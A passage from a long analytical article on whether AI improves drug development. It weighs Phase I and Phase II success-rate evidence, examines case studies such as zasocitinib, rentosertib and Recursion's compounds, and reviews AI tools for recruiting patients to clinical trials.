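If the comparison group's Phase I success rate was 55%, a study would need about 45 AI-enabled programmes to detect a true rate of 75% among them. If the comparison group's rate was 65%, it would need about 170. A larger AI group would also make the 75% estimate more precise. The confidence interval would run from 53% to 89% with 15 successes out of 20, and from 66% to 82% with 75 out of 100.

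A rate of 75% is also no better than the whole industry's in 2006–08, when fewer companies used Phase I to weed out weak drugs. AI-enabled companies may do less of this screening than their peers, which would delay failures without preventing them.

Roland answers that if AI were pushing weak drugs through Phase I, more of them would fail in Phase II, and the AI-enabled programmes' Phase II success rate would fall below that of their peers. It didn't. The reasoning is right, but it only works if the Phase II rate is known precisely. If 30 AI-enabled programmes had finished Phase II and nine had succeeded, the rate would be 30%, which would look normal, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 17% to 48%. With so few programmes, we could miss a fall large enough to cancel the whole Phase I gain.

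AI-enabled programmes could succeed more often than others without noticeably raising the industry's average success rate, which didn't change in 2025. Small companies sponsored 68% of trial starts that year, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026), but most of their programmes may have little to do with AI. If one Phase I programme in 30 were AI-enabled, and those programmes succeeded 75% of the time instead of 47%, the industry's average would rise by less than one percentage point.

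IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* reports a rise in Phase III success in 2024, but AI-discovered drugs can't explain it either, because hardly any of them had reached Phase III by then.

IQVIA has a commercial interest in the subject because it runs trials for drugmakers from Phase I onwards and earns more when more drugs reach the larger trials. Its head of clinical development, Brian O'Dwyer, used the same report in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) to argue that AI may be most valuable for coordinating whole development programmes, which is close to what his division does for clients. The free summary also lists "increased success rates among AI-driven programs" as a key finding, but omits that the increase was in Phase I and appeared only among small companies. Roland's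 account is more careful and includes the less favourable Phase II result. IQVIA's interest is a reason to ask for the missing numbers, but it isn't evidence that the result is wrong.

### What a gain in Phase I alone is worth

Suppose IQVIA's two results are both exactly right, so that AI raises Phase I success from 50% to 75% and changes nothing afterwards. With the round numbers used earlier for the other stages,

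Likelihood of approval = 0.75 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 12.2%

Without AI, the success rate was 8.1%. With AI, a company would get 50% more approvals from the same number of drugs entering trials, which would refute the strongest form of the sceptics' case.

The saving in money is smaller. Santoro points out that all of the gain in BCG's forecast comes in the cheap early stage. A Phase I study costs about $4 million on average, against $13 million for Phase II and $20 million or often far more for Phase III. Every extra drug that passes Phase I goes on to the expensive trials, where most still fail. With the costs from the earlier example of spending at each stage,

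Cost per approval = (12 + 7 + 0.75 × 20 + 0.225 × 90) ÷ 0.1215 = $447 million

The cost per approval was $525 million before, so it falls by 15% while the number of approvals rises by 50%. How much a company gains depends on whether it is short of money or good drug candidates. One with plenty of cash but few promising drugs would gain a great deal, while a small biotech that can barely afford one Phase II trial would gain much less.

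### Better molecules or easier tests?

The most natural explanation for the high Phase I success rate is that AI makes better molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) points out that Phase I mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how the body absorbs and clears it. Design software can optimise many of those properties directly. Phase II mainly tests whether the target was right. Better molecules aimed at ordinary targets would produce the observed pattern, with a high success rate in Phase I and a normal one in Phase II.

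PitchBook's analysts suggest instead that the Phase I rate may reflect better choice of targets. This fits the evidence less well. Better targets should raise success rates most clearly in Phase II, where there is no clear gain. Also, most of the programmes in IQVIA's group used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target, while a smaller share used it to find the target.

Stańczak and Niazi also accept that the figures don't show that AI caused the improvement. Several other factors would produce a high Phase I success rate even if AI had made no difference to the molecules.

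AI-native companies have tended to work on targets that others have already validated. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues similarly say that most AI-derived programmes involve established biology and chemistry, where problems with safety or absorption are less likely. If earlier drugs have shown that blocking a protein is tolerable, the next drug to block it is more likely to pass Phase I.

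The use of familiar targets is probably the strongest rival explanation, but it should help in Phase II too. If AI-enabled programmes work on safer targets than other programmes and still only match the others' Phase II success rate, their underlying performance in that phase may be slightly worse than it looks.

**Repurposed compounds.** A drug that people have already taken for another disease is unlikely to cause unexpected problems in a safety trial, but whether it works against the new disease is still unknown. Such drugs would therefore tend to do well in Phase I and no better than average in Phase II, the same pattern that better molecules would produce. Recursion's early pipeline consisted of existing compounds that the company had used AI to identify, not new molecules it had designed, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*. Not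 all existing compounds have been through human trials, so the effect is hard to estimate. It is likely to be larger in the 2024 count than in IQVIA's, because IQVIA's had a smaller share of programmes in which AI had chosen only the disease or type of patient.

**Disease mix.** About half the studies in the 2024 count were in cancer, so the drugs were not a representative sample of the industry's. This probably doesn't explain the high success rate. Cancer drugs are less likely than average to be approved in Chancellor's data, which suggests that a large share of them would lower the rate, if anything. However, likelihood of approval covers the whole path to approval, not Phase I alone.

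**Company reporting.** Companies choose what to disclose, and they are keener to announce successes than failures. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that much of the outcome data in the 2024 count came from company disclosures rather than independent registries. Some companies call a drug AI-discovered when AI helped with one step, others only when AI was involved throughout. A company could also drop the label after a drug failed, and outsiders might not notice.

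With 21 known successes, it would take about 16 unreported failures on top of the three known ones to bring the success rate down to 52% and remove the whole advantage. That seems like a lot, since 67 of the 75 compounds were still in trials in 2023. But a company can leave a stalled drug on its pipeline page for years.

**Business decisions.** AI-native companies may be less likely than others to stop a drug for business reasons. Their high valuations have made it easier to raise money. A well-funded company can afford to take a doubtful drug into Phase II, while a similar company without the AI label might have to shelve it. If success means moving to the next phase, only the first company's drug counts as a success, even though the trial results were identical. AI-native companies also have another reason to continue, because they need to show investors that their platforms work.

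IQVIA's matching deals with some of these explanations but leaves the most important one untouched. Roland mentions matching only on company segment and size.

| Explanation for the Phase I advantage | Does IQVIA's comparison remove it? |
|---|---|
| Small companies differ from large ones | Largely |
| Companies use the AI label loosely | Largely, because IQVIA verified AI's role |
| AI-enabled programmes choose familiar targets | No |
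| The two groups work on different diseases | No |
| Companies hide failures | Only if IQVIA tracks both groups equally well |
| AI-enabled companies can afford to continue more drugs | Partly, because similar size doesn't mean similar funding |

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that AI-discovered and AI-assisted compounds progress through trials at about the same rates as conventional ones. This conflicts with the high Phase I figures, unless the gap comes from how the review counts drugs that companies dropped for business reasons. The cancer review *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs* finds little independent evidence that AI raises the share of drugs entering human trials that are eventually approved.

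AI probably helps companies make molecules that get through Phase I, because two largely separate counts show an advantage and no single rival explanation easily accounts for the whole gap in the first count. The true advantage is likely to be smaller than the raw comparison of 87.5% with 52% suggests, since most of the biases exaggerate it. The Phase II data support neither side, because they fit the sceptics' expectation of no change but would look much the same if AI had raised the success rate by a useful ten percentage points.

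Without waiting for 140 Phase II results, researchers could test whether any advantage of AI-designed drugs comes from better molecules or easier targets. They could compare AI-designed drugs with other drugs aimed at the same target in the same disease, which would hold much of the biology constant. The crowding that Booth describes would help, because each popular target has drugs of both kinds. If the AI-designed drugs still passed Phase I more often, and the researchers counted business terminations the same way in both groups, familiar targets could not explain the difference.

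## What the most advanced drugs show

The counts contain too few Phase II results to settle the argument, so people on both sides point to individual drugs. The furthest along is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill now under review at the FDA. People disagree about whether to call it AI-discovered, and about several other drugs too, because AI did different jobs in different programmes. It helped chemists improve a molecule in some, and in others it chose the target or matched an existing compound to a new disease. Success in one of these uses is weak evidence about the others.

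### Zasocitinib, a new molecule for a known target

In psoriasis, an overactive immune system causes thick, scaly patches of skin. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, a protein that relays inflammatory signals inside immune cells. The Boston biotech Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug and sold it to the Japanese company Takeda in late 2022 for $4 billion upfront and $2 billion in milestone payments, according to Timmerman Report's *Computation, Chemistry & Culture For Drug Discovery* (2026).

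TYK2 closely resembles a few related proteins called JAKs, and drugs that block those can have serious side effects. Nimbus therefore needed a molecule that bound tightly to TYK2 and hardly at all to the JAKs. It worked with Schrödinger, which makes molecular-simulation software. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) dates the start of the work to around 2016 and gives the main method as free energy perturbation, which estimates whether a small change to a molecule will make it bind more tightly. The simulation gradually turns one version of the molecule into another, once inside the protein and once in water, and calculates the energy change each time.

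Difference in binding energy = energy change in the protein − energy change in water

If the result is about 1.4 kilocalories per mole lower for the new version, that version should bind roughly ten times more tightly.

This calculation starts from the physics of atoms, whereas a machine-learning model relies on patterns in earlier examples. The physics-based calculation can work when a target has few known drugs, but it needs accurate data on the protein's shape and a lot of computing time. A common compromise is to simulate some of the compounds, train a machine-learning model on the results and use it to rank the rest. Nimbus combined simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

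The resulting drug, zasocitinib, binds about 1.3 million times more tightly to the protein TYK2 than to the protein JAK1. *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*, a review of drugs for bowel disease, gives the binding concentrations as 0.0038 nanomolar for TYK2 and 4,975 nanomolar for JAK1, where a lower number means tighter binding. The review attributes this selectivity to a single difference between the proteins' building blocks.

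High selectivity should let doctors block much more TYK2 activity without disturbing the JAKs. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, Takeda's programme lead estimated that zasocitinib blocks about 91% of TYK2 activity over a day, compared with 24% for the usual dose of Sotyktu, an approved TYK2 drug from Bristol Myers Squibb. These estimates combine laboratory measurements with models of drug levels in the body, so they needed testing in patients.

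Takeda compared the two pills directly in a Phase III trial of 606 adults with moderate to severe psoriasis. Neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking which pill. Campbell (2026) reports the results in *EADV 2026*.

| Result after 16 weeks | Zasocitinib (301 patients) | Sotyktu (303 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Completely clear skin, the trial's main goal | 36.5% | 13.9% |
| At least 90% improvement | 62.5% | 34.0% |
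| Doctor rates the skin as clear | 43.2% | 18.5% |

(The commonly quoted figures of 35% and 14% come from Takeda's first announcement.) The gap in complete clearance is 22.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 29. For every four or five patients who take zasocitinib instead of Sotyktu, one more should get completely clear skin.

The drug also beat a placebo in two larger trials, with 693 and 1,108 participants. AIAIAI.FYI reports that 69–71% of participants on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11–13% on placebo. One of those trials also included Amgen's pill Otezla, and Gardner (2026) notes in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that beating Sotyktu was zasocitinib's second win over an approved medicine.

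Zasocitinib's safety looks good, though the FDA will probably examine its rate of serious adverse events. AJMC (2026) reports such events in 3% of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5% on Otezla and under 1% on placebo. Takeda said it had found no notable new safety signals, and the most common side effects were colds, other upper respiratory infections and acne.

The FDA accepted Takeda's application in September 2026 and gave it priority review. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected decision date, while Takeda has specified only the first quarter. Europe's regulator is also reviewing the drug.

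The trial against Sotyktu is unusually relevant to the argument over targets and molecules because both drugs act on the same protein. The difference in results must therefore come from the molecules and their doses. *Probing Allosteric Kinase Modulators as Next Game-Changers in Fighting Neurodegeneration* describes how Bristol's chemists began with a compound from a conventional robotic screen and improved it step by step. Nimbus relied much more on computation, and its drug cleared the skin of more than twice as many patients as Sotyktu did. This supports the argument, made in reply to the sceptics, that a better molecule can make a treatment work better even when the target stays the same.

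This is still a single comparison, and Nimbus had the advantage of coming second. A later team can study the first drug's structure and weaknesses, with or without AI. Sceptics could also accept the whole result without changing their view. In Koller's terms, Nimbus made a better key for a lock that an existing key already opened. Most drugs that fail are aimed at targets that no earlier drug has shown to work.

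### Why Nimbus's research head rejects the label

Much of the coverage credits AI with designing zasocitinib. BioSpace described it as "designed with AI", and *Advancing therapeutic frontiers* calls it "AI-designed". But according to AIAIAI.FYI, Peter Tummino, who runs research and development at Nimbus, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020.

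Tummino's objection to the label is more credible because Nimbus could presumably use the label to attract partners and investors.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, the method, physics-based simulation, predates the recent boom in machine learning by decades, and counting all computer-aided design as AI would mean including many older drugs. Second, as IntuitionLabs stresses, Bristol had already shown that blocking the target, TYK2, treats psoriasis, so this way of treating the disease did not come from AI.

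The second objection relies somewhat on hindsight. Nimbus started about six years before the FDA approved Sotyktu in 2022, and TYK2 was a less certain target then than it looks now. But nobody credits AI with choosing TYK2, so the point about the label still holds.

People who keep lists of AI drugs disagree about which candidate is the most advanced. AIAIAI.FYI calls zasocitinib the closest to approval. IntuitionLabs considers rentosertib, which has only just entered Phase III, the most advanced, and treats zasocitinib as a separate, contested case. They agree on the facts of both programmes but not on what counts as an AI drug.

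"AI-assisted" seems a fair description of zasocitinib. Machine learning helped researchers sort the compounds, but they also used simulation and ordinary chemistry, and no one knows how the programme would have gone without machine learning.

The drug is also a poor example of speed. If work began in 2016 and produced the compound in 2020, the search took about four years, roughly the industry average. An approval in March 2027 would come about 11 years after work began.

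### Rentosertib, where AI chose both target and molecule

Insilico's rentosertib has a much stronger claim to the label. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which lung scarring with no known cause makes breathing steadily harder. Insilico's target-finding software, PandaOmics, picked out the protein TNIK, and its molecule-design software, Chemistry42, generated the compound. One of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

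Some of the design followed established chemistry. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the software worked from the structure of TNIK's "hinge", a part of the protein that many drugs of this type bind to. It generated molecules that could form a hydrogen bond there, and the design included a water-repelling group to fill a deep pocket nearby. People had chosen those requirements based on long experience with similar proteins, and the software searched for new structures that met them.

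The Phase IIa trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 18. One group took a placebo, and the other three took the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and patients stayed on their standard medicines.

The trial mainly tested safety. The *Scoping Review* concludes that patients tolerated the drug, with rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium. Most of the attention went to the results for forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo, a difference of about 119 mL. The rise is striking because existing drugs for this disease mainly slow the decline. Patients on the top dose also had lower blood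 levels of several markers of scarring.

With 18 patients in a group, though, a few people having good or bad days can move the average a long way. Suppose the standard deviation of the change in lung capacity, a measure of how much patients differ from one another, is 180 mL. That number is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a breathing test in a small trial. Then

95% interval = 118.7 ± 1.96 × 180 × √(1/18 + 1/18) = 1 to 236 mL

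The true benefit could be very large or close to nothing.

The 60 mg result is also the best of three doses. Even if rentosertib did nothing, on the same assumption the best of the three group averages would be about 36 mL above the true average by chance. This matters less than it would if a middle dose had done best, because a working drug should have more effect at higher doses. The fall in scarring markers also makes chance alone a less likely explanation. But the real effect is probably smaller than 119 mL.

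Twelve weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years, and all the patients were in China. Insilico also planned a similar trial with 60 patients in the US.

Insilico Medicine went ahead with the Phase III trial, a much better test. It announced the trial in July 2026, in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), and dosed the first patient in September. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and compare the drug with placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast lung capacity declines per year. The trial will also measure the time until a patient's disease first gets worse, which matters more directly to patients than a change in a breathing test.

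The larger numbers help a great deal. A trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ patients per group)

On the assumption above, the Phase IIa trial could reliably detect only a benefit of 168 mL or more. If Phase III has two equal groups and the standard deviation over a full year is 250 mL, it could reliably detect a benefit of about 78 mL or more. A smaller benefit might still be useful, but the trial could easily miss it.

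The trial registry gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well. That first approval would probably be in China, and the FDA may want more data from patients elsewhere.

Rentosertib's results will be worth waiting for because they will test the part of AI drug discovery that sceptics doubt most, finding new targets. TNIK was not an established target for fibrosis, so no earlier drug had shown that the idea worked, as Sotyktu had for its target. A clear success would show that software can find a target worth pursuing in a disease with few good treatments. A failure would be harder to interpret, because either the target or the molecule might be the cause.

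### A rival claim to be first in Phase III

When it announced the first dose, Insilico Medicine (2026) called the study the world's first Phase III trial of a "generative AI-driven innovative drug". But GB-0895, an asthma antibody from the US biotech Generate Biomedicines, had entered Phase III eight months earlier, in January 2026. Generate says it "optimized" the antibody using AI, so whether Insilico was first depends on whether optimising a molecule with AI counts as much as generating one.

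GB-0895 blocks TSLP, a protein that triggers inflammation in the airways. An approved antibody, Tezspire, already does this, so GB-0895 is another case of using AI to improve on a known approach. Generate used AI to make GB-0895 bind very tightly and last longer in the body, so patients would need an injection only every six months.

Generate plans to enrol 786 people in each of two trials. According to the registry, the main results are expected between late 2028 and early 2029, possibly before rentosertib's. Because the target is proven, a good result would mostly be evidence that AI can help make a more convenient medicine. Such a medicine could be very valuable to people who dislike frequent injections, but convenience has little to do with why most new drugs fail.

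### Intismeran, where an algorithm chooses targets for each patient

Intismeran, from Moderna and Merck, is a cancer treatment made separately for each patient. It has gone further than rentosertib, succeeding in a Phase III trial in melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

1. Surgeons remove the tumour, and a laboratory reads the DNA of the cancer and of the patient's healthy cells.
2. Software compares the two and lists the mutations found only in the cancer.
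3. An algorithm predicts which of the mutated proteins the immune system is most likely to recognise, and selects up to 34 of them.
4. Moderna makes a strand of mRNA that carries instructions for those protein fragments.
5. The patient receives injections of it together with Merck's existing cancer drug, Keytruda. The mRNA trains immune cells to look for the fragments, and Keytruda makes it harder for the tumour to hold those cells back.

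Merck and Moderna announced in 2026 that the combination had met two goals in the Phase III trial, INTerpath-001. Patients lived longer without the cancer returning, and longer without it spreading to distant parts of the body. In an earlier trial of 157 patients, the risk of recurrence or death was 44% lower with the combination than with Keytruda alone.

Primack and Rychlewski suggest intismeran may be the industry's most notable late-stage use of AI, but add that it concerns decisions about individual patients more than drug development as a whole. They say AI picks the tumour targets and doctors then use an existing medicine. Keytruda is an existing medicine, but intismeran is new for each patient.

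AI plays a very different role in Merck and Moderna's product than in rentosertib. Insilico used software to find one molecule, and every patient in the trial gets the same one. Merck and Moderna have to run their algorithm again to make the product for each patient, so their trial tested the whole process, including the software.

How good the algorithm is could matter a lot. Suppose each fragment it selects has a 5% chance of producing a useful immune response, and the chances are independent. With 34 fragments,

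Chance that at least one works = 1 − 0.95³⁴ = 83%

If a worse algorithm picked fragments with only a 2% chance each, the figure would fall to 50%. (Both percentages are invented.)

But the trial compared intismeran plus Keytruda with Keytruda alone. It had no group whose fragments were picked at random or by a simpler rule, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the algorithm. It also provides little evidence about whether AI helps companies choose better drug candidates. It is good evidence that a treatment can depend on software for a medical choice and still pass a large trial.

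### Existing compounds for new diseases

Recursion became known for photographing huge numbers of cells and training software to recognise how disease and drugs change their appearance. A compound that makes diseased cells look healthy again becomes a possible treatment. If the compound already exists, this method can save years of chemistry.

REC-994 came from this approach. Recursion tested it for cerebral cavernous malformation, a condition in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain can bleed and cause seizures or strokes. No approved drug treats it. In a Phase II trial, 62 patients took one of two doses or a placebo for a year, and in 2024 the company reported that the drug had met the trial's main goal, safety. On brain scans, lesions appeared to be shrinking at the higher dose. When Recursion followed patients for longer, this apparent effect disappeared, and the company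 stopped the programme in May 2025.

REC-994 "met its primary endpoint" in Phase II and still failed. As with DSP-1181, some counts would record it as a success and others as a failure. This is only one drug, but healthier-looking cells under a microscope were a poor guide to how it would work in patients, which is the problem of predictive validity that Scannell describes.

Recursion has had better results with REC-4881, its drug for familial adenomatous polyposis. People with this inherited disease grow hundreds of polyps in the bowel, and some will almost certainly become cancerous unless surgeons remove much of the bowel. The drug blocks MEK1 and MEK2, two proteins in a pathway that drives cell growth. Other researchers had already made the compound, and Recursion used AI to connect it with the disease.

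IntuitionLabs notes positive early-to-mid-stage results in late 2025. Recursion reported that polyp burden fell by a median of 43% after 13 weeks in about a dozen patients. The trial had no placebo group, but polyps in this disease rarely shrink nearly that much on their own. The planned Phase III trial will have to show that the drug helps patients in ways they notice, such as delaying surgery, and that they can tolerate it for long periods. MEK blockers often cause rashes and other side effects, which people will accept more readily for a few months than for decades.

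Recursion had also been testing the same compound against certain cancers, but dropped that use in November 2024, after merging with Exscientia, as part of what it called a "disciplined strategic prioritization of the portfolio". The record therefore looks better when counted by drug than by drug–disease pair.

The FDA has arguably already approved one AI-discovered drug, Lilly's baricitinib, if finding a new use for an old drug counts as discovery. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* lists it among AI's notable achievements. Lilly sold baricitinib for rheumatoid arthritis before the pandemic. In early 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used their software to search for drugs that might help against COVID-19 and identified baricitinib as a candidate. Large trials later found a benefit, and the FDA approved it for some hospitalized COVID-19 patients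 in 2022.

Most people who say that no AI-discovered drug has US approval leave out baricitinib because it was already on the market with a known safety record, and AI supplied only the idea of a new use. That is sensible, but by the same reasoning Recursion's repurposed compounds shouldn't count as AI-discovered either.

### Drugs that failed, and why

Exscientia's DSP-1181 was one of the first AI-designed molecules to enter human trials, in 2020. The British company and its Japanese partner, Sumitomo, had designed it in only about a year as a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It had a favourable safety profile in Phase I, but Sumitomo dropped it because the study did not meet its criteria for continuing.

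BenevolentAI's eczema treatment, BEN-2293, got further. The company had used its software to identify a family of proteins called Trk receptors as a target, on the theory that blocking them would reduce both itching and inflammation. In April 2023 BenevolentAI announced that the drug was safe in a Phase IIa trial but relieved neither symptom better than a placebo. Sceptics would predict this pattern, in which a drug is safe but acting on its target doesn't help patients. However, the drug was applied to the skin, so it might also have failed to reach the right cells in sufficient amounts. The company cut about half its staff soon afterwards.

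Verge Genomics had a similar disappointment with VRG50635, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) counts it among the field's high-profile setbacks because it never got past an early-stage trial. Verge had looked for targets in data from human tissue instead of relying on mice, which is roughly what many critics recommend. But as Koller points out, such data can't separate the causes of a disease from its effects. Many conventional drugs for ALS have also failed, so this failure is little evidence about AI in particular.

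Schrödinger's SGR-2921 failed on safety, which can happen even when a drug binds exactly as its designers intended. The drug blocked CDC7, a protein that cancer cells need to copy their DNA, and the company was testing it in people with acute myeloid leukaemia. Schrödinger ended development in August 2025 after two patients died and the drug appeared to have contributed to the deaths. Patients in such trials are usually very ill and have run out of other options, which makes side effects more likely and harder to distinguish from the effects of the disease.

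Schrödinger's simulation methods contributed to both SGR-2921 and zasocitinib. A count of AI drugs should therefore include both, with zasocitinib as a success and SGR-2921 as a failure, or exclude both because their design relied on physics. In practice, a successful drug gets far more coverage than one that fails in Phase I, and the drugs with more coverage tend to be the ones labelled as AI drugs.

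These drugs seem to have failed for much the same reasons as conventional drugs. BEN-2293 didn't relieve symptoms, REC-994's promising early results didn't last, and SGR-2921 was unsafe. That fits the sceptics' view that AI hasn't removed the main causes of failure. But these are only the failures that became well known, and so few cases can't show whether AI-discovered drugs fail more or less often than others.

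### What a first approval would prove

If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, journalists will probably call it the first AI drug. Approval would prove that a drug designed with the help of machine learning can reach the market. Like Huynh, sceptics question how often this happens, but few deny that it is possible.

The FDA's decision on zasocitinib will add little information. Chancellor found that almost 92% of applications end in approval, and three successful Phase III trials support Takeda's. Most of the evidence that the drug works is therefore already public, and approval won't make it evidence about AI in general.

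A first approval was also very likely to come eventually, even if AI made no difference. The 2024 count found 75 AI-discovered compounds that had entered trials. If each had the ordinary 8.1% chance of approval,

Chance of at least one approval = 1 − 0.919⁷⁵ = 99.8%

About six of the 75 would succeed on average. If AI doubled the odds, about 12 would, and the chance of at least one success would be almost 100%. A single approval would barely help distinguish between these two possibilities. The final total would help much more, but it will take years to know and will depend on which drugs people agree to include.

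The drugs in this section show how much that choice can matter. Excluding intismeran, whose algorithm works patient by patient, and baricitinib, which was already on the market, five of the drugs have been through a Phase II or combined early- and mid-stage trial and have either advanced or stopped.

| What AI must have done for the drug to count | Moved on | Stopped | Share moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
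| Supplied both the target and a newly generated molecule | Rentosertib | None | 1 of 1 |
| Chosen the target | Rentosertib | BEN-2293 | 1 of 2 |
| Helped substantially with the target, the molecule or the choice of disease | Rentosertib, zasocitinib, REC-4881 | BEN-2293, REC-994 | 3 of 5 |

These shares can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the drugs were chosen because they are well known. But the same five drug histories give 100%, 50% or 60% depending on the definition, and counting intismeran and baricitinib as well would give five out of seven, or 71%. Someone who picks the definition after seeing the results could therefore report a share as low as 50% or as high as 100% without misreporting any trial.

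Before the results come in, a research group could publish a list of all AI-discovered drugs now in Phase I, state what AI did for each, and follow every one to approval or abandonment. This would prevent companies from dropping the AI label when a drug failed and journalists from adding it when one succeeded. The list would not include zasocitinib, which is already past Phase I.

It would be just as easy to read too much into a rejection in March. The FDA might object to a safety finding or a factory problem, and neither would show that AI is bad at designing drugs.

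## Can AI make the trials themselves more likely to succeed?

A drug that chemists found without AI can still go through a trial that relies on it. Many uses of AI in trials save time or money without making a correct positive result more likely.

A trial's power is the chance that it detects a drug's effect when the effect is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35% of the drugs entering Phase II work, that trials have 80% power, and that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Then

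Success rate = 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.025 = 29.6%

Raising the power to 90% would lift the success rate to 33%. Even if trials never missed a working drug, only 37% would succeed, because most of the drugs still wouldn't work.

### Finding patients and choosing hospitals

Every trial has criteria that patients must meet, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a history of certain medicines. Research staff usually check these criteria by reading medical records, much of which is free text written by doctors. A language model can read the same text and compare it with the criteria.

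The most direct evidence that AI screening speeds up enrolment comes from a randomised study published in JAMA in 2025. Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group behind the study, describes it in *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. Researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients to screening by staff or by an AI tool for a heart failure trial. In the AI group, staff only briefly checked the charts that the tool had marked as eligible. Over a set period, screening identified 458 eligible patients in the AI group and 284 in the manual group. Callers who didn't know how each patient had been found then invited them to join, and 35 enrolled from the AI group and 19 from the manual group.

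The lead author said AI could almost halve the time a trial takes to enrol. But so few patients enrolled that the true advantage could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.2 times. More than 90% of the eligible patients in both groups didn't join, so the tool found more people to ask but did little to change the share who agreed. The study also covered only one trial at one hospital group, and three of the researchers hold shares in the company AIwithCare.

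A second randomised study, by Parikh, Kolla, Beothy and colleagues, found no time saving when staff used a language model to review the charts of 355 patients with lung or bowel cancer. Staff using the model were more accurate than staff working alone (76.5% against 71.1%), but took about as long per chart (37.4 minutes against 37.8). The studies probably differ because the Boston tool read the charts first and spared staff from reading most of them, whereas staff in the cancer study still had to review the charts themselves, with the model's help.

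The AI alone was less accurate than human reviewers at screening patients for cancer trials, and staff sometimes relied on it too much, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*. Mendel.ai funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

Another way to divide the work is to let software settle the clear cases. Rosenthal et al. (2025) tested such a system on old records from 731 patients and six breast cancer trials. It resolved 61.9% of cases and passed the rest to people, and the combination was 98.6% accurate. TrialGPT, another matching system, cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study. However, *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* cautions that nobody has yet shown whether such gains carry over to routine hospital work.

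The time an AI screening tool saves depends on how many ineligible patients it wrongly flags. In the meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, these tools caught 91% of eligible patients on average and correctly rejected 74% of ineligible ones. If 100 of 1,000 patients are eligible, such a tool finds 91 of them and wrongly flags 234 others, so staff have 325 charts to check instead of 1,000. But the 74% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 33% to 94%. At 33%, staff would have to check 694 charts.

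Software can also help sponsors widen the pool of eligible patients. A system called Trial Pathfinder uses past patients' records to estimate how looser criteria would affect survival results, according to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*. A sponsor could then drop criteria that exclude many people but don't make the trial safer or its results clearer.

AI could help choose hospitals for a trial by predicting, from records and past trials, which ones will find enough patients. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a 30-year analysis at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which found that slow enrolment, meaning fewer than two participants a year, was systemic. The causes included poor forecasts, overly strict criteria and weak coordination between sites. Neither randomised study tested AI on these problems, so the evidence for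 site choice is much weaker than for screening.

Faster recruitment can affect a trial's result as well as its schedule. *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues, 2026) calls missed enrolment targets one of the most cited causes of trial failure. If a trial designed for 80% power recruits only 60% of its planned patients, its power falls to about 58%. A tool that filled the remaining places would restore the planned power, but in a trial that would have filled up anyway, it would save only time.

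### Why development times still got longer

Bijan Salehizadeh, the investor who fears that AI's uses in development will be "surface level", told Primack and Rychlewski that those uses would include statistics and closing the database once a trial has enrolled. He doubts that AI will be used to open a trial at hundreds or thousands of sites around the world, negotiate with each one, enroll patients or monitor the data.

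The Boston study is good evidence against this view on enrolment, because the AI tool got more patients into a real trial, which is more than a surface-level improvement. But the study took place inside one organisation, with its own records and staff. A global trial has to deal with many record systems, languages and privacy rules, and *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* notes that developers have tested most matching systems on records in English. The study provides no evidence on site negotiation, so Salehizadeh's objection still stands there.

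The industry's timelines also support Salehizadeh's view so far. Roland reports that total development time rose in 2025 to match its peak of the past decade, and names enrolment as a critical contributor to longer trials. If AI had already fixed recruitment across the industry, the improvement should have shown up in these timelines.

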